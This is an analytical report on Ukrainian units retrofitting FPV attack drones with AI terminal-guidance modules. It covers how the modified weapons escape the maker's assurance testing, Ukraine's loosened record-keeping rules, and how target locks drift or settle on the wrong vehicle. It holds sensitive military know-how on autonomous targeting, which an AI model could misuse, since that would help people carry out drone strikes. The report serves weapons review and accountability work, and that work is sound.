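# Field modification of autonomous weapons outside the manufacturer's assurance process

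## What weapon assurance is and why front-line units change their drones

Field modification of an autonomous weapon is a change to its hardware, software or settings after delivery, made by or for the unit that uses it. The war between Russia and Ukraine has made the practice common. Soldiers, volunteers and small companies there add guidance modules to cheap drones, replace their software and build in functions that the original maker never offered. A weapon's assurance process consists of the tests, documents and approvals that give grounds to trust that it behaves as specified. These cover the weapon as its maker tested it, so after any such change, an engineer or military lawyer who has to judge the weapon must work out how far they still apply.

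A brigade might receive a batch of FPV (first-person-view) drones, which are small, cheap quadcopters that a pilot steers through a live video feed, often into the target itself. The drones work as their maker intended, but the pilot has to fly them all the way in, and they crash if Russian jamming drowns out the radio signal near the target. A technician in the brigade's workshop then attaches an Underdog to each one. Underdog is a small module from NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that builds no drones and makes this add-on for other manufacturers' weapons. As The New York Times reported in *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), the pilot still flies the modified drone until it is close to the target, then puts a cursor over a building or vehicle on the screen and confirms. The software then steers without needing a radio signal. The drone can now finish an attack with its pilot cut off,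 which its maker may never have tested. By the end of 2025, NORDA had provided front-line units with more than 50,000 of these modules.

### The parts of an FPV drone

The airframe carries the motors, the battery and the explosive charge, and its weight and balance largely determine how the drone handles. The flight controller, a small circuit board mounted on the airframe, reads motion sensors and adjusts the speed of each motor many times a second, so that the drone turns steadily when the pilot moves the stick. It runs on firmware, the stored software that controls a device's basic functions. The drone's electronics also hold its failsafe, the action it is set to take when it loses its control signal, such as cutting the motors and falling.

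The radio link carries steering commands to the drone and sends back video from its camera, which is usually the pilot's only view of the target. An enemy can jam either signal.

An added computer changes what a basic FPV drone can do. It reads the camera image, follows the object the pilot has marked from one frame to the next, and gives the flight controller the steering commands that would otherwise come from the pilot. Engineers use "target lock" for the state in which the software follows a marked object (NORDA calls it "pixel lock") and "terminal guidance" for the automatic steering in the last part of the flight. A drone that carries a separately made module is called the "host drone".

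FPV drones are easy to alter in this way. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a single type of airframe that becomes a bomber, a reconnaissance drone, a radio relay or a one-way attack weapon as soldiers swap what it carries. Guidance also comes as a swappable module, a compact chip with software and sometimes its own camera, which companies design to work on many platforms. Because these modules fit almost any drone, some will end up on drones that nobody has tried them with.

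### How an assurance process works

The US Department of Defense published its rules for weapons of this kind in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive does not bind Ukraine, but it describes in some detail the steps that any careful assurance process goes through.

The process starts with testable requirements for what the weapon must and must not do. The US, for example, requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator. A plain FPV drone might be required to come down within a stated distance after losing its signal.

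Next the developer, meaning whoever designed the drone, module, firmware or AI model, fixes a baseline. This is the exact combination of hardware, software and settings to which the assurance evidence applies, such as a specific airframe, a flight controller with a specific firmware version, and a specific failsafe setting. Without a baseline, it is unclear which drones a test result covers, because drones in the same crate may run different software.

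Verification then checks whether the weapon meets its specification. For example, a tester cuts the signal repeatedly and records whether the failsafe acts each time. Validation is harder, because it checks whether a weapon that meets its specification also does its job in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon can pass verification and still fail validation. The New York Times watched an Underdog-equipped drone chase a car across farmland for half an hour, closing in after every lock whatever the driver did. This is good evidence that the tracking function works. But the car was slow and alone, the flights took place in daylight, and no branches or power lines stood in the way, so the trial is much weaker evidence of how the drone would perform against a truck in traffic on a road under fire.

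If the evidence is good enough, a responsible official approves the weapon for a stated use. For most autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense requires approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before the weapon enters service. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use do not require the senior review, but they still need testing and a legal review, in which a state checks that a new or changed weapon is lawful.

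The last step, control of later changes, continues for as long as the weapon is in service. Changes made after the initial operational tests must be appropriately tested to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The directive also makes the senior commanders of US forces responsible for ensuring that nobody modifies a weapon to operate outside the approved categories without specific approval.

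### Why old evidence does not automatically carry over

Two concepts in the directive show how a modification affects the evidence. An operating state is the system's condition at a given moment, and a state transition matrix sets out which states can lead to which others. A plain FPV drone has roughly four states: switched off, armed on the ground, in piloted flight, and in failsafe. Four states allow 4 × 3 = 12 possible transitions between them. Terminal guidance adds a fifth state, target lock, and five states allow 5 × 4 = 20. Most of the eight new transitions should never occur (a drone should not go straight from armed on the ground to target lock, for example), but someone has to check that they cannot. US testers must examine each new or revised state separately if the Pentagon's test director orders it, and a change to the matrix may mean repeating operational tests on the whole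 system.

Target lock also changes what happens when a drone loses its signal. A maker's test report on an ordinary drone would say that signal loss ends the attack, but a drone in target lock continues. Near the occupied village of Borysivka, Russian jammers had twice stopped ordinary attack drones on their way to a warehouse. A Ukrainian crew then sent a Bumblebee, a drone with built-in terminal guidance from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It lost its connection during the descent, kept adjusting its own course and exploded against the building's outer wall.

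For an FPV drone with an added guidance module, the maker's test results sort roughly as follows.

| What the maker tested | What the module changes | Does the old evidence hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Handling in the air | Adds weight and draws power | Only after new flight tests |
| Behaviour when the signal fails | In target lock, the drone flies on towards the target | Not for the locked state |
| The pilot's screen and controls | Adds a lock display and a new command | No; pilots need new training and new trials |
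| The explosive charge and its safety devices | Nothing, if the module has no connection to them | Probably, once someone has confirmed the separation |

So a reviewer can keep some of the earlier results, but only where someone has given a reason why the change does not affect them.

Test evidence for the module itself has the same limits. According to The New York Times, early Underdog modules could steer a drone over the last 400 metres to its target, and by summer 2025 the fifth version of the software could do so over 2,000 metres. A truck seen through the same camera from five times the distance looks one fifth as wide and one fifth as high, so it covers one twenty-fifth as many pixels. Trials of the early version therefore prove little about whether the module can hold a lock at full range. Each pairing of software version and drone type is also a separate baseline, so five versions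 on ten types of drone make fifty baselines, and Ukraine has far more than ten types.

### Jamming, and the pace of the war

Units accept these gaps because the unmodified drone so often fails. Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and was expected to produce more than 4.5 million in 2025, over 2 million of them FPV drones, according to *Game of drones*, an October 2025 commentary from the Warsaw-based Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and that Ukraine fields around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

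Jamming has grown along with drone use. Russia has placed thousands of jamming systems along the front, and OSW cites estimates that jamming neutralised up to 75 percent of the drones both sides used in 2024. That figure may be out of date, since both armies have changed their equipment. But in 2026 CSIS still called the continuous link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Hills and the curvature of the Earth can also break the link, often just as a low-flying drone nears its target.

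Terminal guidance addresses this problem directly. Drawing on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. CSIS summarizes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges allow for anything from 3.5 to eight times. It also counts a strike as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius", which is a loose standard for hitting a tank. However, technicians, including a captain who integrates new technology for Ukraine's 13th Khartia Brigade, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced drones tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts can be true, because the module helps most when the signal fails or the pilot is a beginner, and the interview figures do not separate those cases from flights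 by experts with a clear signal.

Both armies also counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can affect, though these drones cost more, manoeuvre less well and carry a smaller charge. OSW estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes still fail to destroy their target, in part because of armour and other physical protection. A guidance module does not solve that problem, because it does not make the charge any stronger.

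Brigades modify drones in their own workshops because formal approval takes too long. An adversary can copy a hardware design within weeks, according to CSIS, and each new countermeasure requires another change. In December 2024 Ukraine began to require suppliers to certify their drones against technical standards and obtain an expert assessment for each model. The rules were meant to bring order to a supply that came partly from volunteers in home workshops and varied widely in quality, but OSW found that they lengthened procurement and hampered the delivery of urgently needed drones. Since June 2025, a Ministry of Defence online platform has let brigades in key sectors order FPV drones directly from selected suppliers. This shortens the wait for new drones but doesn't update the ones brigades already have that can no longer get past enemy countermeasures.

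### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

How much testing and approval a modified drone needs depends partly on how much it now does by itself. Ukraine has no formal legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, according to CSIS, and Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for anything unmanned. The American definitions are the usual reference. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats them as the leading example of a "standard view" that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share.

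Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator, even if an operator watches it and can call it off. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a certain formation of tanks, but not "any tank of this model". The distinction depends on whether the operator or the weapon chooses which object or person to attack, not on which of them does the steering. The Department of Defense expressly counts terminal guidance towards a selected target as a semi-autonomous function, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection.

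Most drones that units have modified with added guidance are semi-autonomous weapons, meaning the pilot picks the target and the software flies the drone to it. This assessment is based on how the known modules work and what observers have seen, because nobody has published a count by class. The New York Times, after 18 months of visits to manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units, knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a combat mission, and found that drones under full human control remained far more numerous than semi-autonomous ones. However, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points to systems that can already operate fully autonomously but that armed forces field as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. Those limits are a weak safeguard when a unit can rewrite the weapon's software.

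The US rules also have a lower boundary, which excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). An ordinary FPV drone arguably falls under this exclusion because its pilot steers it until impact. If so, adding a guidance module brings the drone under the directive for the first time, with all the testing duties described above, even though a human still chooses every target.

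These definitions may soon change. The latest version the Congressional Research Service lists dates from January 2023, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September. No replacement seems to have been public by 3 November 2026, because Lundgren and Wood still quoted the 2023 wording as the American definition in a draft of that date.

### Factory modules, purchased modules and home-made changes

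A reviewer can have very different evidence about two drones that fly the same way in target lock, depending on who installed their guidance.

Some drones leave the factory with a guidance module installed. The module is then part of the baseline, not a field modification. The drone maker can test the complete weapon and answer a reviewer's questions about it, although the reviewer may still find the tests poor.

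When a unit buys a module and fits it to drones it already has, as in the Underdog example, the module's developer and the drone's developer may each have sound evidence about their own product without having tested the two together. Ukraine has begun to accept guidance modules as separate products through codification, its procedure for entering a product in the military supply catalogue so that the forces can buy and issue it. A module's catalogue entry does not establish how it behaves on a particular drone. Tests of the combination are still needed to show whether the flight controller follows the module's commands smoothly, and whether the failsafe or the target lock takes priority if they conflict when the signal drops.

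Changes that a unit or its volunteers write themselves leave the fewest records. Free, open-source software for recognising objects in images has made this work much easier, and many drones with autonomous functions run on ordinary hobby computers such as the Raspberry Pi. The people making the changes may know the local jamming better than any company does, and they can hear from the pilots the same evening what went wrong. But no outside developer has tested the result, and the only evidence is whatever they wrote down. If the drone came from a home workshop, its original configuration may also be uncertain, since two drones of the same name can differ in parts and settings before anyone modifies them.

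One drone can also combine these origins. A unit may take a model with factory guidance, add a purchased camera and rewrite part of the firmware, so a reviewer has to trace the origin of each change separately.

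## Tracing a modification: who made it, who allowed it and what was recorded

Many of the changes a reviewer has to trace happen in a unit's own workshop, between a drone's delivery and its first combat flight. In June 2026 ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency, described one such workshop, which belongs to the Korsar Unmanned Systems Battalion of the 38th Separate Marine Brigade.

### Inside the Korsar workshop

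The brigade staffed the workshop with its own marines, choosing those who understood electronics and could solder. One specialist assembles drones, and another looks after signal repeaters and ground equipment. A marine with the call sign Manuti, who helped repair helicopters in civilian life, installs the firmware and tests the systems.

Most drones arrive fully assembled. The team checks their components and firmware, corrects any shortcomings and runs tests before a mission. Manuti told ArmyInform that serious factory defects are rare, but that almost every drone needs changes to suit the battalion's missions and conditions. A manufacturer's test report therefore rarely describes a drone as this battalion flies it. How much that matters depends on the size of the changes, and "modification" in ArmyInform's account could mean anything from an adjusted setting to new equipment.

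Small changes can matter too. Manuti explained that each drone has its own settings for stable flight, and that installing different firmware can ruin its handling. He both installs the firmware and tests the result, and in such a small team there may be nobody better qualified. But someone who misunderstands a setting during installation may well test it with the same misunderstanding. ArmyInform mentions no written record of firmware versions or test results. The workshop may keep one, and a reviewer should ask for it early.

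The marines also stay in touch with manufacturers, who correct some shortcomings in later batches. A reviewer therefore needs the batch or serial number as well as the model name.

Manuti complains that there are too many models and configurations. He would pick several of the most effective models, give them common equipment packages and settings, and build more of them, so that the workshop could work faster.

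### How the rules changed

Ukraine regulates such changes mainly as a matter of property. Much of the paperwork is there to account for drones as units receive them, hold them, use them up and write them off.

Under the older rules, reconfiguring a drone required permission from the Logistics Forces Command. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Про затвердження Змін до Порядку списання військового майна у Збройних Силах України* (2023), an order on writing off military property, allowed certain repair units to take parts from a wrecked weapon before the paperwork to scrap it was complete. They needed a decision from a central supply service and had to enter the removal in the logbook. A unit that wrote off a drone after using it in combat also had to attach a report on the drone's technical condition before the launch.

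In July 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lifted its flight rules for all single-use drones and for small reusable ones under 15 kilograms. Such exemptions last until three months after martial law ends, according to *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*. Most types of drone also no longer need an entry in the aircraft register, and a unit commander can authorise the operators of small drones by a written order. Yulia Marushevska, who heads the ministry's reform office, argued that units could not meet the old requirements amid intense fighting, with so many types of drone and such fast-changing technology. Some requirements were dangerous, such as the duty to mark a drone with its operator's contact details. An FPV drone that flies into its target is presumably single-use, so the flight exemption would cover it whatever it weighs.

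In autumn 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence handed decisions on reconfiguring drones to the units. According to the ministry's *Simplified write-offs of equipment and streamlined UAV reconfiguration*, a unit may now reconfigure any drone with whatever components it considers necessary, and needs only one document, an "act of change in technical condition". The unit's commander approves the act, and nobody higher up has to endorse it. Dismantling a drone is more restricted. Before a drone enters service, a unit may dismantle it to pass the parts on. After that, it may dismantle only systems that have lost or used up some of their parts, or been damaged, where repair is impossible or uneconomic.

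The same reform reduced the records kept of a drone's last flight. A unit now writes off all the drones it launched in a day with one act and no longer has to attach a condition report from before the launch. For combat losses more generally, the ministry has set a closed list of attachments, which includes the act of change in technical condition, if the unit reconfigured the drone, and the logbook, if one is available. BRDO's *Write-off of military property* (2025), by a Ukrainian policy institute that helped prepare the amendments, gives the same list. Officials may not request anything else, so they cannot make a write-off conditional on a test report. It is less clear whether a unit must attach the act of change when it writes off a drone used up in an attack, because the ministry also states that write-offs after a launch require no additional acts.

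From 1 January 2026, units could buy drone components with their general funds; previously they could use only special funds. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Military units will be authorized to procure drone components* presents this as a way to adapt drones quickly to specific missions. The change will probably lead to more modified drones, but the purchases also leave invoices, which can help a reviewer identify an added part.

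On 2 March 2026 the Cabinet also loosened the rules for manufacturers, according to the law firm Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*. The forces can now buy an unmanned system on the strength of the manufacturer's own quality certificate, with no additional state oversight, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. Manufacturers also approve their own technical specifications and register them without the state customer's agreement. In return, they bear full responsibility for the quality of the product and the content of the specifications. Codification still includes a technical evaluation, but the state no longer has to confirm an urgent need for the product. The reform moved in the opposite direction from the certification rules of December 2024. It means that a reviewer has to rely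 largely on the manufacturer's own account of the original product.

Eight days later the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine signed Order 127, *Про затвердження Змін до деяких нормативно-правових актів Міністерства оборони України* (2026), which changed how units account for their equipment. A unit that dismantles an unmanned system now keeps separate accounts for the drone, its control equipment and its components. A unit generally needs only the supplier's invoice, which it signs, to record a delivery from a Ukrainian supplier. Units also no longer draw up a technical-condition act when they hand over drones or components. The wording does not make clear whether this applies only to new, unused equipment. If it covers used drones too, a modified drone can pass from one unit to another without a report on its condition.

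### Who has to test the combination

The manufacturer is responsible for the drone as delivered, and the commander signs for the modification. But neither the ministry's summary of the reconfiguration rules nor BRDO's account names anyone who must test the modified drone, and Order 127 adds no such duty. The summary may omit a duty that the order itself contains, so a reviewer should read the amended write-off procedure, Order 81, before concluding that nobody has to test. If the published accounts are complete, Ukraine requires a signature but not the appropriate tests that the US directive calls for.

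In Ukrainian property accounting, "technical condition" is a grade, so the title "act of change in technical condition" can mislead by sounding like an engineering report. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's instruction on accounting for military property, *Про затвердження Інструкції з обліку військового майна у Збройних Силах України* (2017), sorts equipment into as many as five categories, from new and unused to unfit and due for write-off. BRDO calls the act a "quality-status change report", which is closer to the accounting sense. Such a document can show that a drone gained or lost a part without showing that anyone flew it afterwards.

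The requirement for an act may not cover software. The ministry describes reconfiguration as assembly and disassembly, and BRDO writes of "completing and de-completing" a system. Both expressions refer to parts. Replacing firmware neither adds nor removes a part, so a workshop could reasonably conclude that it needs no act. Yet according to Manuti, this kind of change can leave a drone hard to control.

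Ukraine's military aviation rules set a stricter standard. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Зміни до Правил інженерно-авіаційного забезпечення державної авіації України*, a set of amendments to the engineering rules for state aircraft, counts modification as a form of maintenance. It also defines a release certificate, in which an authorised person from an approved organisation certifies that the maintenance or repair was done properly. The certificate describes the work, gives its completion date and identifies the signatory. It is unclear whether these rules apply to FPV drones. A brigade workshop could hardly seek approval as a maintenance organisation in the middle of a battle, but any workshop could write a short signed statement of this kind.

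Korsar's technicians test their modified drones before missions, but another workshop under more pressure could skip the tests without breaking any of the reconfiguration rules described here.

### What the record should contain

A good record lets someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the exact combination of hardware and software that flew. Ukrainian accounting rules already require part of this record. Units must account for all military property, whatever its source, which would include a guidance module from volunteers. They record its quantity, condition, factory serial number and value, but none of these entries identifies the software installed on it.

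The ministry's summary does not list the fields in the act of change, but they may resemble those in a related form. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Акт вилучення комплектуючих елементів* (2024) is a form for removing component parts that a unit stores separately from the weapon. It has spaces for the approving officer, the date, a commission, and the weapon's name and number. Entries marked "probably" in the table below are based on this likely resemblance or on the purpose of the act of change.

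| What to ask for | Why it matters | Does the Ukrainian act record it? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's serial number | Drones of one model can differ between batches | Probably |
| Parts added or removed | They determine which of the maker's tests still apply | Probably |
| Software versions and settings, before and after | The same parts can behave differently under other software | No indication that it does |
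| Date of the change | It separates earlier flights and tests from later ones | Probably |
| Who did the work | This person can explain what the paperwork leaves out | Unknown |
| Who approved it | The reviewer can ask what the approval relied on | Yes, the unit's commander |
| What was tested, how, and with what result | This is the most direct evidence about the combination | No indication that it does |

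The entry on tests should include a short description, not just a tick. ДНДІ ВС ОВТ's *Акт випробувань* (2024), a sample report from Ukraine's state weapons-testing institute, covers drones in heavy electronic warfare. It opens with the object of the tests, the instruction that authorised them and the standard programme and methods they followed. No workshop can write such a report for every drone, but a technician can note in a few lines which drone flew, what software it ran, what the pilot tried and what happened.

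Suppose a battalion receives an FPV drone in summer 2026, adds a purchased guidance module and replaces the firmware. A reviewer could expect to find the manufacturer's certificate and specifications, invoices for the drone and the module, and the act of change. If the battalion passes the drone to a neighbouring unit, there may be no condition report. If that unit launches it on the same day as thirty others, one write-off act covers all thirty-one. None of these records is certain to identify the firmware.

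While a drone is intact, a technician can usually read the firmware version from the device and compare the parts with the maker's specification. An attack normally leaves little to examine, so the reviewer depends on the workshop's records or on surviving drones from the same batch. These are weaker evidence because the workshop may have changed its settings from one drone to the next.

### Speed, variety and lost traceability

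The ministry defends local authority by arguing that requests to the Logistics Forces Command took extra time and several paper documents, and that needs differ between sectors of the front and keep changing. This is a strong argument because jamming changes quickly. Local authority may also leave better records than the old permission procedure. If units could not meet the old requirements, as Marushevska argued, some of them probably made their changes without the paperwork. A commander can sign an act the same day, so busy workshops may be less likely to skip it.

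Units also choose much of their own equipment on the ministry's ordering platform, DOT-Chain Defence, which gives manufacturers direct feedback from units near the front, as Rozouvan reported for Janes in *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes*. Combat units had received more than 1.5 million drones and other items through it by November 2026, according to *Що потрібно бойовим підрозділам* (2026) in the government newspaper Uriadovyi Kurier.

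In under nine months of 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence codified 650 unmanned aircraft systems and approved them for use, the state news agency Ukrinform reported in *До експлуатації у ЗСУ з початку року допустили 650 безпілотних авіаційних комплексів* (2026). The ministry counts more than 500 drone manufacturers, up from seven at the start of the full-scale invasion. The drones therefore vary widely before any workshop modifies them, and each brigade can add to that variety by altering each model in its own way.

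Manuti's complaint weakens the argument from speed, because he wants fewer configurations so that he can work faster. Fewer configurations would also help reviewers, who could test a few common ones properly. But if every brigade flew the same few models with the same settings, one successful Russian countermeasure could work along the whole front.

Lost traceability can also distort what the state learns from combat. NACP, Ukraine's corruption-prevention agency, reports that a ministry order now bases drone requirements on battlefield data and on effectiveness verified in combat. This is a real check, although it comes only after use, and it works well if the data separate modified drones from unmodified ones. If they don't, a manufacturer gets credit for a hit that a workshop's module made possible, or blame for a crash that a workshop's firmware caused. The ministry may then buy more of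 a drone that performs well only after unrecorded changes.

Records could be improved without taking authority away from commanders. The old procedure was slow because requests went up to the Logistics Forces Command with several documents attached. Workshops could add the firmware version and a line about the test to the act of change they already fill in, without reviving those requests or the extra paperwork. The ban on requesting extra documents would not prevent this, because the act of change is already on the permitted list. The ministry would also have to make clear that a software change alone requires an act.

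## Assessing an added terminal guidance module

Once the records show that a workshop added a guidance module, the reviewer has to find out how that module behaves on that drone. Modules differ in how far they steer, what they do when the signal fails and how many types of drone their developers have tried them on. Most published figures on these modules come from the companies that sell them.

### From the pilot's mark to impact

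Once the pilot has marked an object and confirmed the choice, the software repeats a short cycle many times a second. VGI-9, a Ukrainian company that writes guidance software, explained the cycle to the journalists Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko for *Robot war is delayed*. The module takes a frame from the camera, cleans up the image and looks for the marked object. It then works out a steering correction, which has to allow for the drone's load, gusts of wind and the target's movement, and passes it to the flight controller.

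Software can find the object again in two main ways. The simpler method searches each frame for the patch of light and dark that the pilot marked. The other uses a neural network, a program trained on many example pictures, to recognise the object as a truck or a tank. A module can combine the two. An assessor needs to know which method a module uses because the methods fail in different conditions.

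As long as the radio link holds, the pilot can take back control until just before impact. If the link drops, the module keeps guiding the drone and nobody can recall it, as happened in the Bumblebee attack near Borysivka. The pilot cannot predict when the link will fail, and it often fails during the final descent, just when the pilot has the closest view of the target. An assessor should therefore count the confirmation of the lock as the last assured human decision.

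A pilot who loses only the video can still cancel the attack but can't see whether there is a reason to. If only the steering link fails, the pilot may see a civilian walk up to the truck but can't intervene.

A drone can fly for more than a minute after the pilot locks it onto a target. The Lupynis-10, an FPV drone with built-in guidance, has a top speed of 80 kilometres an hour, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on military technology. At that speed, the last 400 metres take 18 seconds and the last 2,000 metres take 90 seconds. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 90 seconds, which may take it from an empty road into a village. A longer guidance range lets the pilot lock on before the jamming starts, but it lengthens the time between the last assured decision and the impact.

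### The Underdog field trial

C. J. Chivers of The New York Times watched the car chase one summer afternoon at the edge of fields in western Ukraine. NORDA sent out a black SUV whose driver carried a two-way radio. Janusz, the test pilot, sat in a van wearing video goggles and flew an unarmed drone up to about 60 metres, where its camera showed the SUV less than a mile away. When he moved the cursor over the car, a small on-screen window opened with a steadied close-up. He selected pixel lock, a red banner appeared, and he lifted his hands from the controller.

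The drone went into a slow dive and within seconds had almost reached the windshield. Janusz then took over and steered it away. He repeated the attack from more than 150 metres up and again took control at the last moment.

These flights show that the pilot could break off an attack very late. But Chivers noted that the conditions were easy, with a slow, lone car in clear view in daylight. The trial also left two gaps.

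Because Janusz broke off the dives, the tests could not show where the drone would have struck or whether the lock would have survived the last few metres, when the car fills the picture and there is little time to correct an error. His override also needed a working radio link. Underdog is meant for situations where that link is lost, but Chivers describes no flight in which the team cut it on purpose. An assessor could test both the final metres and the loss of signal by cutting the link to an unarmed drone and letting it hit an unoccupied target vehicle.

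At one point the drone turned towards the company's van, and the cursor briefly showed that Janusz, the pilot, could lock on to himself. He steered away. The software would apparently have accepted the van as a target, so only his judgement protected the people inside.

### Underdog, TFL-1 and FireFly

Nazar Bigun, chief executive of the vendor, NORDA, told the technology site ITKeyMedia that Underdog needed eight months of continuous fixes to get from the first samples at the front to a version ready for production. He said many of the faults were impossible to reproduce in a laboratory. That is a good reason not to rely on bench tests alone.

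NORDA also releases new software every week or two, so a module stored for three months may be six to thirteen updates behind. The product's functions have grown too. Military Aerospace's *Palladyne AI and NORDA Dynamics plan integration of swarm and terminal-guidance autonomy* lists target recognition among them, so a current Underdog may do more than the one Chivers saw.

The Fourth Law makes a competing module, TFL-1. According to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, a summary of reporting by Le Monde, it steers the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres and has three modes: manual tracking, AI targeting and a neural-network mode for armoured targets. An assessor should ask for test results in each mode that the unit uses. Ukraine's Arms Monitor also gives 500 metres for the module, but 500 to 1,000 metres for the Lupynis-10, the company's own drone with TFL-1 on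 board. The camera or airframe may explain the difference, in which case a range measured on one drone may not apply to another.

TFL-1 also has a cruise mode. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that if jamming cuts off the pilot, the drone can continue along its course until control returns. If the maker's failsafe was for the drone to fall when it lost the signal, the drone could now fly on with its explosive charge, even though nobody has marked a target. The assessor should find out how far the drone flies if control never returns, and where it comes down.

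FireFly, a guidance kit for munitions that drones drop, had reached some Ukrainian brigades by October 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Firefly High-Precision Guidance Kits are Already Being Supplied to Ukrainian Units* (2026). The kit adds wings and a steering tail to an ordinary munition, and the bomber drone automatically controls the munition as it falls. The volunteer organisation Aerorozvidka developed FireFly with a unit of the Ministry of Defence, and a company makes the kits under licence for about $200 each.

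The Fourth Law's TFL-2, launched in 2025, steers the drone, calculates when to drop an unguided munition and releases it automatically.

The last assured human decision depends on the product.

| Module | What it steers | For how long | Last assured human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog | The host drone | Up to the last 2,000 metres, by NORDA's figure | Confirming the lock |
| TFL-1 | The host drone | The last 400 to 500 metres | Confirming the lock |
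| TFL-2 | The host drone | The approach to the release point | Activating the attack, since the release is automatic |
| FireFly | The falling munition | From release to impact | Releasing the munition, unless the maker can demonstrate a way to divert it |

### Factory fitting and unit fitting

TFL-1 reaches the front both as a separate part and inside finished drones. In September 2025 Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest makers of FPV drones, announced mass production of its Vyriy-10 with the module as standard equipment, as Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*. By then The Fourth Law had been supplying modules to combat brigades for several months.

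A production line can give every drone in a batch the same camera, flight controller and firmware, so one set of tests covers them all. Vyriy's chief executive, Oleksii Babenko, said his team had tested the new systems. However, according to Defence Matters' *Ukraine’s low-cost ‘fire-and-forget’ kit brings autonomy to the FPV battlefield*, nobody had published independent test data, and the companies had released no figures for recognition range, the delay between image and steering, or how often the software locks onto the wrong thing. A reviewer can ask Vyriy for its test results.

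When a unit installs the same module itself, The Fourth Law may already have tested it with that drone model, because it has integrated TFL-1 with drones from more than a dozen manufacturers. According to Anisimova (2025), in *Ukrainian company TFL launches mass production of FPV drone targeting system TFL-1*, the module fits the vast majority of drone models at the front, although it does not work on fixed-wing aircraft. In Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *Ukraine’s Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, NORDA calls Underdog a universal module for both quadcopters and fixed-wing drones.

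People who have to install such modules are more cautious. Oleksandr Soloshchenko, chief engineer of the drone maker General Cherry, told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that guidance systems work only with specific hardware, such as certain flight controllers. If the factory changes components, it has to integrate the software again. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, listed the difficulty of refitting finished drones among the technology's drawbacks. Even NORDA told ITKeyMedia that varied drone hardware was one of its main challenges, and it now works with drone makers to install Underdog at the factory.

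These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A vendor can call a module compatible once it connects to a drone and the drone flies, even if no one has measured how often that combination holds a lock on a target.

A reviewer can therefore ask the module's developer whether it has flown the module on this drone model with this camera and flight-controller firmware. If it has, its results should apply to the unit's drone, provided that the workshop installed the module correctly and changed nothing else. If the developer has not flown that combination, the workshop's own test flights may be the only evidence about it.

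Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but interest had collapsed by June, according to Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the guidance developer Twist Robotics. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, he said that another company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without any training, and units configured them badly. Sakharchuk has an interest in blaming a cheaper rival. But his account fits Soloshchenko's remark that pilots need extra training to work with guidance, and it suggests that a reviewer should check who trained the installer and the pilot.

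FireFly's manufacturer has a better arrangement for equipment that a unit already owns. The unit sends the company a list of the munitions it wants to use. The company records their weights and dimensions, does several test drops at a range and adapts the kit. By its own account, the company therefore tests each combination before the unit relies on it, but several drops can reveal only frequent faults.

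Factory fitting loses some of its advantage once someone changes the software. A new version of TFL-1 takes minutes to install, so two Vyriy-10s from the same batch can soon behave differently.

### How a lock fails

A guided drone can miss because the software loses the marked object or because it follows the wrong one. A drone that loses the object may crash in a field, while one that follows the wrong object may strike people or property that nobody chose to attack. Both count as misses in a hit rate, so an assessor should ask for a separate count of each.

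A truck that covers a few pixels of the image at long range soon fills it as the drone approaches, so simple tracking software has to keep updating its picture of the truck. Each update can include a little of the hedge behind it, and these errors can add up until the software is following the hedge. Vision researchers call this drift and have studied it for decades. Drift is much harder to document in combat, because the drone normally destroys itself and a pilot who has lost the video knows only that it missed.

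Trained software can also move the lock by design. Mex, a pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade, told Reuters that his system is trained to recognise cars and motorcycles (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). He seems to say that if he places his mark while still two or three kilometres from a car, the software moves the mark onto the car. This helps him when the road is otherwise empty, but if an ambulance is driving beside an army truck, the same correction could put the lock on the ambulance. A tester can check for this by placing marks slightly off target near two similar vehicles and recording where the lock settles.

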